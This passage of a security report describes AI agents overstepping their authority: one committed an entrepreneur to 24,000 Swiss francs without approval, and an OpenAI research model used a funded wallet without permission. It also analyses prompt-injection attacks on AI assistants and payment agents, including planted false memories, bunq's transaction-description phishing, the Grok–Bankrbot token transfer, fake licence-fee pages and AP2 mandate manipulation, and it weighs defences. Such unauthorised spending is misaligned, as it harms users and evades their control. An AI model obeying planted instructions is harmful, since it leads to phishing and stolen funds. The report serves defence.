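Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, also tested whether a false memory can be planted. They hid the instruction in a document that the user asked the assistant to read, then measured whether the assistant saved a false memory, whether it retrieved that memory in a later conversation, and whether the memory then changed its behaviour.

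The wording mattered a great deal at the first stage. A fake user review planted preferences and beliefs in GPT-5.5's memory in 4.2 percent of tests, but a template the researchers had refined by trial and error succeeded in 99.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more resistant to the refined template, which planted preferences and beliefs in 64.2 percent of tests and memories about actions, such as how to use a tool, in only 6.5 percent.

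In later conversations on a related subject, the system retrieved false preferences and beliefs 90 to 95 percent of the time. Once retrieved, they changed the assistant's behaviour in 42 percent of tests on GPT-5.4 and 85 percent on DeepSeek V4 Pro. For GPT-5.5, multiplying the three rates gives about 50 percent (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54). Pulipaka and colleagues report combined figures of 41 to 74 percent across the six models.

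The combined rate was at most 1 percent on unrelated subjects. A false memory about money transfers would therefore probably go unnoticed until our user asked about them, and a deployer who tested the assistant with general questions would miss it.

The researchers also tried attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude. On each site, 24 of 25 attacks planted the memory. The researchers had picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the result confirms that the live products were vulnerable but doesn't give a general success rate.

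An assistant's own notes can also distort its later answers, even when nobody has planted anything in them. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark during a chat about something else, such as organising a garage. The assistants' notes then mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. With these notes in memory, four of the five models more often left out information that the user needed for a decision, by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 5 to 7 points for the other three. Much of this increase may come from having any earlier chat in memory, because the remark itself had a clear effect only on DeepSeek.

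### The two-cent transfer at bunq

A banking assistant reads text written by strangers whenever it summarises an account, because anyone who sends money can write the payment description. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, tested this risk in a controlled demonstration at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They report no real victims.

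The testers sent €0.02 to an account and put instructions for the assistant in the transfer's description. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the app passed the records, including that description, to the model. The model followed the instructions and presented a phishing message as a request from the bank to log in again. The message appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions. The attack didn't require an assistant that could move money, because the customer would have handed over the details the attacker wanted.

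bunq's assistant already had filters. They failed because the planted text looked like ordinary transaction data when read by itself. Vissers and Van hamme discussed several fixes with the bank, including restrictions on links and on which transaction fields the assistant receives. They say that they and bunq then confirmed that the fixes worked, but not which ones the bank chose. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, so it benefits from the conclusion that filters aren't enough.

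bunq's public statements describe the assistant, called Finn, more generally. When the bank launched it, Tweakers' *Bunq introduceert AI-chatbot Finn voor beantwoorden vragen over financiën* reported bunq's assurance that Finn starts every conversation with a clean slate. That protects against false memories, but it wouldn't prevent this attack. The planted description stays in the account's records, and the assistant can fetch it again in any later conversation.

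bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026) presents people's trust in such assistants as an opportunity for Finn. That trust would also make a phishing message from Finn more convincing than the same message in an email.

A second bank had a related flaw that could do more damage. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes tests on the company's own business account. Planted text made the bank's website run an outsider's code while the customer was logged in. The text could arrive in a PDF invoice or in the references of two one-cent transfers. In the transfer demonstration, the testers repeated some of the instructions in their request to the bank's assistant, so they didn't show that the transfers alone were enough. The bank fixed the flaw two days after the report by making the website display the assistant's answers as plain text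 instead of running any code in them.

### Controls on prompts, memory and links

A "Summarize with AI" button and a bank transfer need different controls because they deliver instructions to the assistant differently. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) classifies memory attacks by who writes the memory, and by how the biased content and the instruction to remember it reach the assistant. The button puts both in what looks like the user's own message, while a web page or bank transfer puts them in material that the assistant should treat as data.

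When a link pre-fills a prompt, the assistant should display the whole prompt and wait for the user to send it. Realtid's *Ett klick räckte* reports on a flaw called Reprompt, which the security company Varonis found in Microsoft Copilot. Copilot treated text in a link as if the user had typed it, and one click could expose information the user had shared earlier. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

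Some people will send a pre-filled prompt without reading it, so the software should also refuse to let such prompts change its memory. An organisation can search its email and chat messages for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Microsoft has published search queries for this, but a match shows only that someone received or clicked a link, not that an assistant saved anything.

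An assistant should ask the user before saving any note that names a company, a source or a payee, or that sets a rule for later actions. The request should show the exact sentence it would save. *Remembered as Brief* shows how readily assistants turn a remark into a note, and people will stop reading these requests if they get too many. The assistant could therefore save harmless preferences, such as a favourite language, without asking.

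Some systems use a separate program to write memories after a conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that this program may process planted text before any check can stop it. The confirmation step should therefore come right before the memory store, so that it covers every program that writes to the store.

**Record where each memory came from.** In a test from *MemoryDojo* (2026), an instruction planted in an agent's first session was still in the memory supplied to it before session 20. The researchers could trace it because the memory had a link to the session that created it. For our user, a useful record would look like this:

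| Stored memory | Origin | Confirmed by the user? | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends her mother £300 a month | The user's own message | Yes | Planning transfers |
| Prefers one named transfer service | A prompt pre-filled by a link | No | None; delete it |
| Her mother has changed banks | An email | No | None until she confirms it |

The record should also link each memory to the conversation or document it came from, because deleting a suspicious fact isn't enough if the system can still retrieve its source. *MemoryDojo* describes a search that returned 12 facts, none of which contained the planted text. The system then added seven past episodes linked to those facts, and one of those episodes contained it.

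The software can **put tags around third-party text** and tell the model never to form memories from it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this along with written warnings. The table gives the percentage of test documents that planted a preference or belief when the model managed its own memory. In the "adapted" columns, the attacker had revised the text to get past the defence.

| Model | No defence | Simple warning | Refined warning | Refined warning, adapted | Tags and simple warning | Tags and simple warning, adapted |
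|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 16.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 6.2 | 64.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 | 0.4 | 25.2 | 68.2 | 56.4 |

Neither approach was best for every model. Tags worked well on Kimi and badly on DeepSeek, while the refined warning was much weaker on Kimi once the attacker had adapted to it. Deployers have to test these defences on the model they use, and test them again after an upgrade.

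Marking text is also less reliable against attacks that try to make an agent act. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tested tags with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs that includes banking and travel. The tags made no useful difference, with attacks succeeding 50.5 percent of the time without them and 53.0 percent with them.

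It is safer to keep unnecessary text away from the model. A customer who asks how much she spent last month needs the amounts and dates but not the descriptions that senders wrote, so the app shouldn't pass the descriptions to the model.

**Restricting links in the output.** An assistant that summarises transactions has little reason to link to an outside website. The app can remove every link except those to the bank's own pages, and show the rest of the answer as plain text. Blue41 also recommends preventing assistants from freely asking for login details. Ordinary code can enforce the rule on links without deciding whether a message is malicious. A planted message could still give the customer a phone number to call, which is harder to stop and would need a separate check.

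**Reviewing and deleting memories.** Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise and clear the memory from time to time. This control comes last because it depends on someone noticing a false entry that looks like a preference. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but the explanation comes from the same assistant with the same memory. A better check before an expensive decision is to ask the question again with memory switched off. If the assistant then ranks a different transfer service first, the saved memories are worth checking, although answers can also vary by chance.

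### Separating reading from acting

Even with these controls, a single model may both read a stranger's text and decide what to do next. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, gives these jobs to two separate models. *ToolFence* (2026) outlines how CaMeL works. Suppose our user types, "Send Mum's £300 to the account in her latest email."

1. The first model sees the trusted request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the account number and sends £300 to it.
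2. A restricted interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. That model returns a value in a fixed format, in this case an account number, and can't call tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and keeps the label as the program uses the value.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. The amount came from the user, but the account number came from an email, so a rule could require her approval.

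A sentence in the email asking for another £2,000 can't add a second payment, because the first model finished the program before any model read the email. The email could still trick the second model into returning a thief's account number. The labels and rules are meant to catch this, but they can do so only if the deployer has written a rule for it.

With this security, agents complete fewer tasks, and how many fewer depends on the type of task. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that CaMeL kept attack success near zero on AgentDojo while completing a high share of the tasks. But only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. CaMeL completed a far smaller share of the 60 tasks in their own benchmark, all of which require such changes.

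For instance, a checkout page may tell a shopper to log in first. The instruction is genuine, but a program written before anyone saw the page has no login step. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same limit in other designs that plan only from the user's request.

CaMeL also needs more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The models' output rose from about 13,000 to 456,000 tokens over the whole test. Hosted models cost $5.40, or $18.37 with the most expensive extra check on what the screen showed. The undefended agent ran on the researchers' own hardware, so they counted its cost as zero.

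When an attacker keeps trying, limits on what an agent can do still protect users better than filters do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that revised its text according to which attempts succeeded. Most other defences weakened, but some of these limits continued to work. Attacks succeeded most often when the user left the choice of action to the text, as in "do whatever this email asks".

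CaMeL therefore suits our user's monthly payment, where the steps are known in advance. It suits her original request less well, because the steps for opening an account depend on which service the agent picks. A deployer could split that request between two agents. The first, with no access to money, would read widely and recommend a service. After the user has chosen a service, the second would set up the transfer from a fixed plan.

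### When the actions are safe but the summary is wrong

CaMeL limits what an agent does, but it can't make a summary accurate. If a bunq customer asked a CaMeL-style assistant for her recent transactions, the program would fetch the records, have the quarantined model summarise them, and show her the result. A planted transaction description couldn't add a transfer to that program, but it could make the quarantined model write a false request to log in again, which the program would display. The customer might then enter her details on the thief's website, where the assistant's security rules don't apply.

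The same design only partly protects memory. Text on a web page couldn't make the agent save a memory, because the first model writes the program without reading the page. But a "Summarize with AI" link puts its instruction in the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted. The first model would then write a program that summarises the page and saves the memory the company wanted. Deployers who separate reading from acting still need to show users pre-filled prompts and ask them to confirm memory writes.

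A deployer can protect the summary by having the model write less of it. A bank's app can take dates, payees and amounts straight from its database and use the model only to work out what the customer is asking for. For transfer services, the summary can be a fixed form with spaces for the fee, the exchange-rate margin, the pesos received and the delivery time. The model fills each space with a quotation and a link to the page it came from, and ordinary code checks that the quotation appears there.

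If the model finds no exchange-rate margin, or leaves it out because of a planted instruction, the form shows "not found" for it. The code can't check whether a quoted page is accurate, and the form covers only the questions that the deployer included. But before agreeing to a transfer, our user would see that the margin was missing, and could ask for it or choose another service.

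## How agents have been made to pay

A fake request to log in again, like the one in the bunq test, costs the customer money only if she responds to it. An agent with a wallet, a saved card or a bank login can pay a thief without her doing anything.

Reports about such payments mix four kinds of evidence. In a confirmed loss, money left someone's account, and the provider or a public record confirms it. In a live attempt, someone has published instructions for agents to pay, but there may be no victim. A laboratory result comes from a test without real money, and a hypothetical is a scenario that nobody is known to have carried out. One case, from May 2026, is clearly a confirmed loss that began with text written by a stranger, and the evidence for the other cases is weaker.

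### Grok's reply becomes a payment order

Bankrbot is an AI agent that makes cryptocurrency transactions for people who write to it on the social network X. On 4 May 2026 it reported sending 3 billion DRB tokens to a stranger. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the tokens came from a wallet assigned to Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on X.

The attacker neither obtained nor needed the wallet's private key, the secret code that normally authorises a transfer. Bankr, the platform behind the bot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. Bankr's developer, who posts as 0xDeployer, says that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Bankrbot therefore treated a post from Grok's account as an order from the wallet's owner. Grok writes its posts in reply to strangers, so anyone who could get it to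 post a payment order could spend the money.

CryptoSlate reconstructs the attack in four steps:

1. The attacker found a Bankr membership token in Grok's wallet. The token had reportedly expanded the transfers that the wallet could make.
2. They posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok decoded it in a public reply, which tagged Bankrbot and asked it in plain English to send the tokens.
4. Bankrbot read the reply as a command and made the transfer.

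The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain. The earlier steps are less certain because the Morse code post has disappeared and CryptoSlate had to rely on other people's posts about it.

Grok had no direct access to the money, and decoding a message is an ordinary request for a chatbot. Bankrbot had access, but it received a normal sentence of the kind it was built to act on, so a filter for suspicious wording would have found little to flag. CryptoSlate suggests checking decoded text before Grok publishes it. That might have helped, but a chatbot's operator can't know every program that acts on its replies. The program that makes the payment is better placed to check whether the owner wanted it.

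An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored all replies from Grok, so that one language model's output wouldn't be treated as commands by another. 0xDeployer says the developers didn't carry that rule over when they rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account, and owners can now stop the bot from acting on any X replies. The second control is more useful to other owners, since other accounts also post text written by language models.

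The transfer is sometimes valued at $200,000, but that is the top of a range. CryptoSlate puts the tokens' value at $155,000 to $200,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, puts it at $150,000 to $200,000. These are market valuations, and selling 3 billion tokens at once might have brought in less. According to 0xDeployer, 80 percent of the funds came back, and Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. The owner recovered most of the money only because the person holding it agreed to return it. The remaining tokens are worth $31,000 to $40,000 on CryptoSlate's range, and some reports described them as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

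Bankr had a separate loss later that month. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* reports that 14 wallets lost at least $170,000 and that Bankr promised full compensation. The article attributes the loss to the same weakness between Grok and Bankrbot, citing Yu Xian, a co-founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist. But Yu's post of 20 May says this explanation came from a reply by Bankrbot itself. The loss is confirmed, but its cause is not, because a bot's account of its own failure is poor evidence.

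### A $3 licence fee for software that doesn't need one

The security vendor Zscaler found a scam involving much smaller sums. Its paper *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that poses as documentation for Python software. The attacker packed the site with search keywords, so a coding agent looking up an error message might open it.

The attacker placed text outside the visible area of the page, where an agent would still read it. According to this text, the error occurs because a licence key is missing, and a developer key costs $3. The attacker repeated the claim in JSON-LD, a format for describing websites to search engines. Zscaler thinks some agents may give this format more weight than ordinary text.

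The site accepts card payments through Stripe, a legitimate payment company, or about 0.0012 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displays a fake key. Having received a key, the agent may well report that it has dealt with the problem.

The same attacker had ten repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code, all linking to similar websites. Their pretexts included settling copyright disputes and downloading market analyses, according to SC Media. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media he suspects the attacker chose sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. That is plausible, but the attacker could also have chosen a low price because it looks normal for a developer tool. At $3 each, the attacker would need more than 50,000 payments to match even the lower estimate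 of the Grok transfer.

Nobody has shown that an agent outside the laboratory paid. The attacker's Ethereum wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that the payments came from earlier scams. The site also shows its fee to human visitors, so a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had made it. The wallet's history can't rule out victims, though, because card payments through Stripe don't appear on a blockchain. Few people would investigate a missing $3. To confirm a case, an investigator would need both a payment record and a log showing that the agent had read the page.

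### What 26 models did with the fee

Zscaler built its own agent to test whether the page could work. The agent could browse the web and make payments in an isolated environment with no real funds. Zscaler instructed it to help developers with coding problems and to decide for itself which tools to use, and ran it with 26 language models.

Four of the models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All four have successors. Using a large or expensive model didn't protect users in this test, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's leading model when it came out.

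Four of the 26 models paid, or about 15 percent, but this isn't the share of real agents that would pay, because a few models account for most use and Zscaler doesn't weight its results by popularity. Zscaler also reports only whether each model paid, not how often it paid over repeated runs. Language models can respond differently to the same page, so some of the 22 that didn't pay might pay on another attempt.

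Zscaler gave the agent no spending limit because it wanted to measure the greatest possible exposure. The result therefore shows which models would try to pay, but not which deployed agents would succeed. A spending limit may make little difference for a $3 fee, because a limit low enough to block it would also block many purchases that a user wants.

### The fake DeBank and the missing comparison

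Zscaler also found a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, at a similar web address. The copy contained no request for payment. Hidden text instructed AI systems to treat the copy as the official site and to rank it first for searches about DeBank, including searches about whether DeBank is safe. The attacker also named DeBank's real domain as the publisher in the page's metadata.

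Zscaler removed the payment tools from its agent and asked the same 26 models which addresses they would trust for DeBank. The answers depended on what else the models could read:

| What the model saw | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the real DeBank site | None |
| The fake site and other web sources, without the official address | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

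The task was easy for every model when the real site was available, which supports checking addresses against an outside record, as with the Russell & Bromley copies. The other two rows are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 accepted the site when it had additional sources but apparently not when it saw the site alone, the opposite of what one would expect. With so few errors, the difference could be due to chance or to the different wording Zscaler used in the two tests. The table does not show that either model is worse than the other 24.

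Fake sites like this can cost users far more than a $3 fee. Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) reports that a user asked ChatGPT where to exchange one cryptocurrency token for another and received a link to a fake version of the exchange service Sceptre. He connected his wallet and approved unlimited spending, which let the attacker's program withdraw any number of his tokens. On 12 June it took about 1.9 million, worth around $2.1 million by his estimate.

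Blockchain records confirm the withdrawal, but only the user's own report links it to ChatGPT. The loss was more than ten times the size of the Grok transfer, though no agent made the payment. The user followed a bad recommendation and approved the transaction himself, so asking him to confirm it wouldn't have prevented the loss. He needed to know that the address was wrong and that the approval had no limit.

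### Forcepoint's $5,000 instruction

Other researchers have searched the web for planted instructions, and only some of those they found concern money. In April 2026 Sewani, a researcher at the security vendor Forcepoint, published an analysis of ten examples from live websites, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Two of them seek payments. One, in page code that browsers don't display, gives a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for completing the transfer. The other uses the page's metadata to direct agents to a Stripe donation link.

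The remaining eight have other aims, such as stealing login keys, deleting files or sending visitors to a particular website. One is meant to make AI systems credit the site's author and suggest hiring him as a consultant. Some look like jokes or protests, such as an instruction to write a poem about corn and another to insert the word "cows" repeatedly.

The PayPal instruction was a live attempt, but its purpose is uncertain. Sewani takes its exact amount, link and steps as signs of an attack meant for immediate use. These details show that the writer thought about how an agent would pay, but a prankster or researcher could have included them to see what would happen. Sewani names no victim, reports no payment and doesn't connect the $5,000 to any task a user might have given the agent.

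Forcepoint's search method also limited what it could find, so its ten examples are not an estimate of how common these instructions are. Its software looked for stock phrases that tell a model to ignore its previous instructions or address it as a language model. Sewani notes that articles about security use the same phrases, which creates false alarms. The search would miss a page that stated a false licence fee without using any of these phrases. Google ran a larger search, using a collection of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. That search left out social media, where the Grok attack took place.

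### A hypothetical refund

An attacker could also use an agent to take money from a shop instead of from the agent's user. Unit 42 describes how this might happen under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard that Google introduced in January 2026 for purchases by agents. The scenario is hypothetical, and Unit 42 wrote it with the help of language models.

A fraudster lists a cheap item on a marketplace and hides an instruction in the product page. Someone buys the item and later asks their shopping agent to return it. The agent opens the page to find out how returns work and reads the hidden instruction to skip checking that the item has been sent back. It requests an instant refund with a false tracking number, and the merchant pays without receiving the item. Unit 42 imagines criminals using bots to make 10,000 such returns in an hour.

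This would work only if the shop's own system issued refunds without checking the tracking number. A hidden instruction can change what the shopper's agent asks for, but it can't remove a check that runs on the merchant's computers. It's also unclear who would lose the money, because the fraudster is the seller in this scenario. The refund would hurt someone else only if the marketplace or another merchant paid for it. As a precaution, merchants can still treat a customer's agent as they would any stranger asking for a refund.

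### Reports from autumn 2026

More recent reports describe risks and mistakes in agents' spending, but none of those below shows an outsider making an agent pay. In September, a group of banks warned that shopping agents could increase fraud (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The six banks came from five countries, according to Știrile ProTV's *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru*. The risks they raised include exposed card details and agents that steer people to payment methods without protection.

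Before the Christmas shopping season, researchers were still finding assistants that recommended fake shops. Hayes's *AI Shopping Bots Are Falling for AI-Built Scam Stores* relays a CBS report that the AI search service Perplexity called a counterfeit shop the official site of the clothing brand Stussy. The data company Spokeo had identified 65 shops imitating 60 major brands by 15 November. Another company, Podqi, found that over 18 percent of chatbot answers drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid" website, a much broader category than scam shops. An agent with permission to buy could pay a fake shop it recommends, but these figures don't measure how often that happens.

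Agents can also overspend without any attacker. An American entrepreneur asked one to get him a speaking opportunity at Davos, and while he slept it committed him to spending 24,000 Swiss francs without his authorisation. Știrile ProTV attributes this case to a New York Times report from March. In June, an OpenAI research model needed tokens to test a cryptocurrency app, failed to get free ones and used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value because they belonged to a test network (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*).

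In both cases the agent was pursuing the task it had been given. An unauthorised payment alone therefore does not show that someone manipulated the agent. An investigator has to look at what the agent read before it paid.

### What the cases have in common

People often explain these attempts with a four-part pattern: untrusted text, authority to pay, a plausible reason connected to the task, and an amount too small for anyone to review. The table compares that pattern with the cases and with RUSI's hypothetical invoice.

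| Case | Untrusted text | Authority to pay | Reason given | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankrbot | Grok's public reply to a stranger | Wallet tied to Grok's X account | None reported | $155,000–200,000 | Confirmed loss, 80% reportedly returned |
| Fake software documentation | Hidden text and metadata | The agent's payment tool | A key needed to fix an error | $3 | Live attempt; 4 of 26 models paid in the laboratory |
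| PayPal instruction | Undisplayed page code | Any saved payment login | None described | $5,000 | Live attempt |
| Refund | Hidden text on a product page | The shop's refund function | Instructions for a return | Price of the item | Hypothetical |
| RUSI's invoice | Hidden text in an emailed invoice | Permission to pay routine bills | A bill that looks genuine | Under £1,000 | Hypothetical |

Every row in the table involves untrusted text and authority to pay. Not every row involves a plausible reason or a small amount, and the largest transfer had neither. Those two features help an attacker get past a check, and apparently there was no check between Grok's reply and the transfer. The letssendit skill didn't need hidden text on a web page, because users had already installed its instructions to pool money.

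A plausible reason helps an attacker when the model itself decides whether a payment is legitimate. A coding agent that needs to fix an error has a reason to buy a missing key, whereas a request to send someone $5,000 has nothing to do with its work. Nobody has tested the two instructions side by side, so it isn't certain that the reason made the difference.

The money-transfer example shows how hard it can be to judge such a reason. Suppose the agent reads on a comparison page that it must pay a £2 verification fee to see the exchange rate for Manila. Transfer services do charge fees, £2 is small compared with the £300 the user wants to send, and nothing on the page would reveal that the claim is false. But the user mentioned paying only her mother, so the agent could ask her about the fee or look for it on the service's official website, using an address from a trusted list.

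Small payments also add up when an organisation runs many agents. If 500 coding agents each paid a $3 fee every month, the organisation would lose $18,000 a year. A manager who reviews only payments above $50 would see none of them, but a monthly total for each new payee would show $1,500 going to an unfamiliar company.

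## Setting payment limits that hold when the agent is deceived

Filters, source checks and separating reading from acting make an agent harder to fool, but not impossible to fool. A deployer who lets an agent pay therefore needs to know how much an attacker could take when those defences fail. In the worksheet for the money transfer, the worst loss from paying the wrong person was the whole balance. Payment limits reduce that worst-case loss even if neither the agent nor the user notices anything wrong.

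### The roles and mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by agents. Google announced it in September 2025 with backing from more than 60 firms, including American Express and Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away.

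In the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, five roles share the work of a purchase. One company can play several of them.

| Role | Job | Can it use a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase | Yes, normally |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what she is authorising and collects her consent | No |
| Credential provider | Checks the authorisation and releases a payment credential, such as a card token | Optional |
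| Merchant | Signs the checkout and completes the order | Optional |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the credential is for this checkout and takes the payment | Optional |

The specification treats any role that uses a language model as a potential attacker. It also requires ordinary code to do all verification, even in roles where a model handles the conversation.

A mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider and the processor. Each has an open form, which sets conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, and a closed form, which authorises one finished checkout. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly, while one who plans to be away signs the open mandates in advance and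 the agent signs the closed ones later.

### One purchase from request to receipt

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a pair of $199 trainers. If the user is away, the purchase goes like this:

1. The user asks for the trainers. The agent drafts open mandates that allow one pair of that model from one named merchant. The trusted surface displays them, and the user consents with a fingerprint or similar check. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. In the sample data, the checkout mandate expires after an hour.
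2. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout listing one pair at $199 with 30-day returns.
3. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that checkout and signs both with its own key.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandates, including the user's conditions, and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandates with its own cart and the user's conditions, then starts the payment. Its processor checks that the token is for this checkout.
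6. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

A hash, a short string that software computes from a text, ties the payment to the goods. Changing a single character of the text produces a different hash. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the merchant's signed checkout. If someone substitutes a $299 checkout after the agent has signed, its hash doesn't match the one in the mandates, and verification fails.

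In AP2, the open payment mandate can limit the allowed payees, the size of each payment, the total budget, the frequency and the dates. Our user could allow one payment a month, at most 12 times.

But the payee in her payment mandate would be the transfer service, because that is the business she pays. Her mother's account number would be a checkout detail, and AP2's standard checkout constraints cover only merchants and items. A thief could therefore change the account number without changing the payee, amount or date she had authorised. To prevent this, the developer would have to define an extra constraint for the receiving account, which AP2 permits, or have her approve each finished checkout.

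### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a particular text and that nobody has changed the text since. It doesn't prove that the product was a good choice or that the payee is honest, since a fake shop can also validly sign its own checkout.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested the first of these gaps in January on the older version 0.1. They built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. With the user present, they asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten normal trials, it ranked products sensibly. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted. The mandates remained valid throughout. The experiment measured rankings,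 so a user who looked closely could still have refused the shoes.

In a further ten trials, Debi and colleagues played a malicious user trying to get other people's details. The agent exposed another user's data twice. Ten trials are too few for a precise rate, but any rate above zero is a serious failure for a payment system. The researchers recommend checking each data request against the authenticated user's identity, outside the model.

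Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2 of AP2 in August for *Beyond the Mandate*. They catalogued 48 threats across five ways of deploying it and rated eight as high risk in at least one of them. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own testbed and demonstrated five attacks that together covered all eight high-risk threats.

One of these attacks raises the user's spending limit without forging anything. The user asks for one camera costing no more than $50. A second model in the agent compares draft mandates with the request, but a careless update to its instructions lets it accept differences that seem justified. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation and that the payee will be chosen at checkout. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee, so the agent drafts an open mandate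 with an $80 maximum and no restriction on the payee. The trusted surface presents both as headroom, and the user approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and the payment passes every check.

The limit failed because the merchant had helped write it. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum, point out a missing payee restriction, and reject any maximum above the user's own limit. The last check requires the user to enter her limit herself, for example in a box on the screen, because the agent drafts everything else there.

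Another of the attacks makes the agent use an older version of AP2. When the agent searches for a merchant, the attacker replies with an identifier that looks almost exactly like AP2's. An agent that compares identifiers loosely accepts it and falls back to version 0.1, which lacks some of version 0.2's defences against reusing a mandate. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a purchase can also go ahead without AP2 if either the merchant or the agent's platform doesn't support it. A deployer who relies on mandates should therefore make the software refuse to pay when the exact version it expects is missing.

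These demonstrations show how the attacks work, but not how many real deployments are vulnerable. The risk ratings also assume that the deployer has added no defences.

### Payees whose identity nobody has checked

Money can go to the wrong party even when nobody has deceived the model. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), a preprint from Ariel University in Israel, reports 33 flaws in the software that connects agents to payment services. Eleven are in CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents; eight are in Fetch.ai's uAgents framework; and 14 are in the sample code for AP2 version 0.2.0.

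When a CoralOS server hires an agent from another server, it asks that server for a wallet address and pays whatever address comes back. Louck ran the CoralOS code against a rogue server, and the code accepted the attacker's wallet as the recipient. The uAgents framework looks up other agents' network addresses in a central directory without checking that each address belongs to the right agent. Anyone who can alter the directory's replies can receive messages meant for someone else, including payment details.

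A better model wouldn't prevent either problem, because the software doesn't use the model to check the address. Louck also tested an attack that does depend on the model, in which a service description told agents to send payments to an attacker. Across 1,440 trials with eight models, GPT-4o mini and two others followed the instruction at least 99 percent of the time and GPT-4o did so 68 percent of the time, while three models never did. A deployer who chose one of those three could still pay the wrong wallet through CoralOS.

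Louck's proposed defence is a gateway between the agent and the services it uses. Among other checks, it looks up the payee's published identity record to confirm that the wallet address belongs to the payee. It blocked all six wallet and identity attacks in one test, although Louck designed both the attacks and the defence. If the gateway has no way to look up identities, it records the payment and lets it through. A deployer should set it to refuse the payment instead. A verified identity also shows only who the payee is, and a dishonest business can have one.

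The evidence on AP2 is weaker, because Louck confirmed only one of the 14 flaws against a running server and found the rest by reading the code. Louck considers three of the flaws to be gaps in the specification, one of which leaves restrictions on payees unenforced. But the specification tells the credential provider to check every constraint in an open mandate, so that problem may lie in how implementers apply it. A deployer can check by attempting a small payment to a payee the mandate doesn't allow and seeing whether the provider rejects it.

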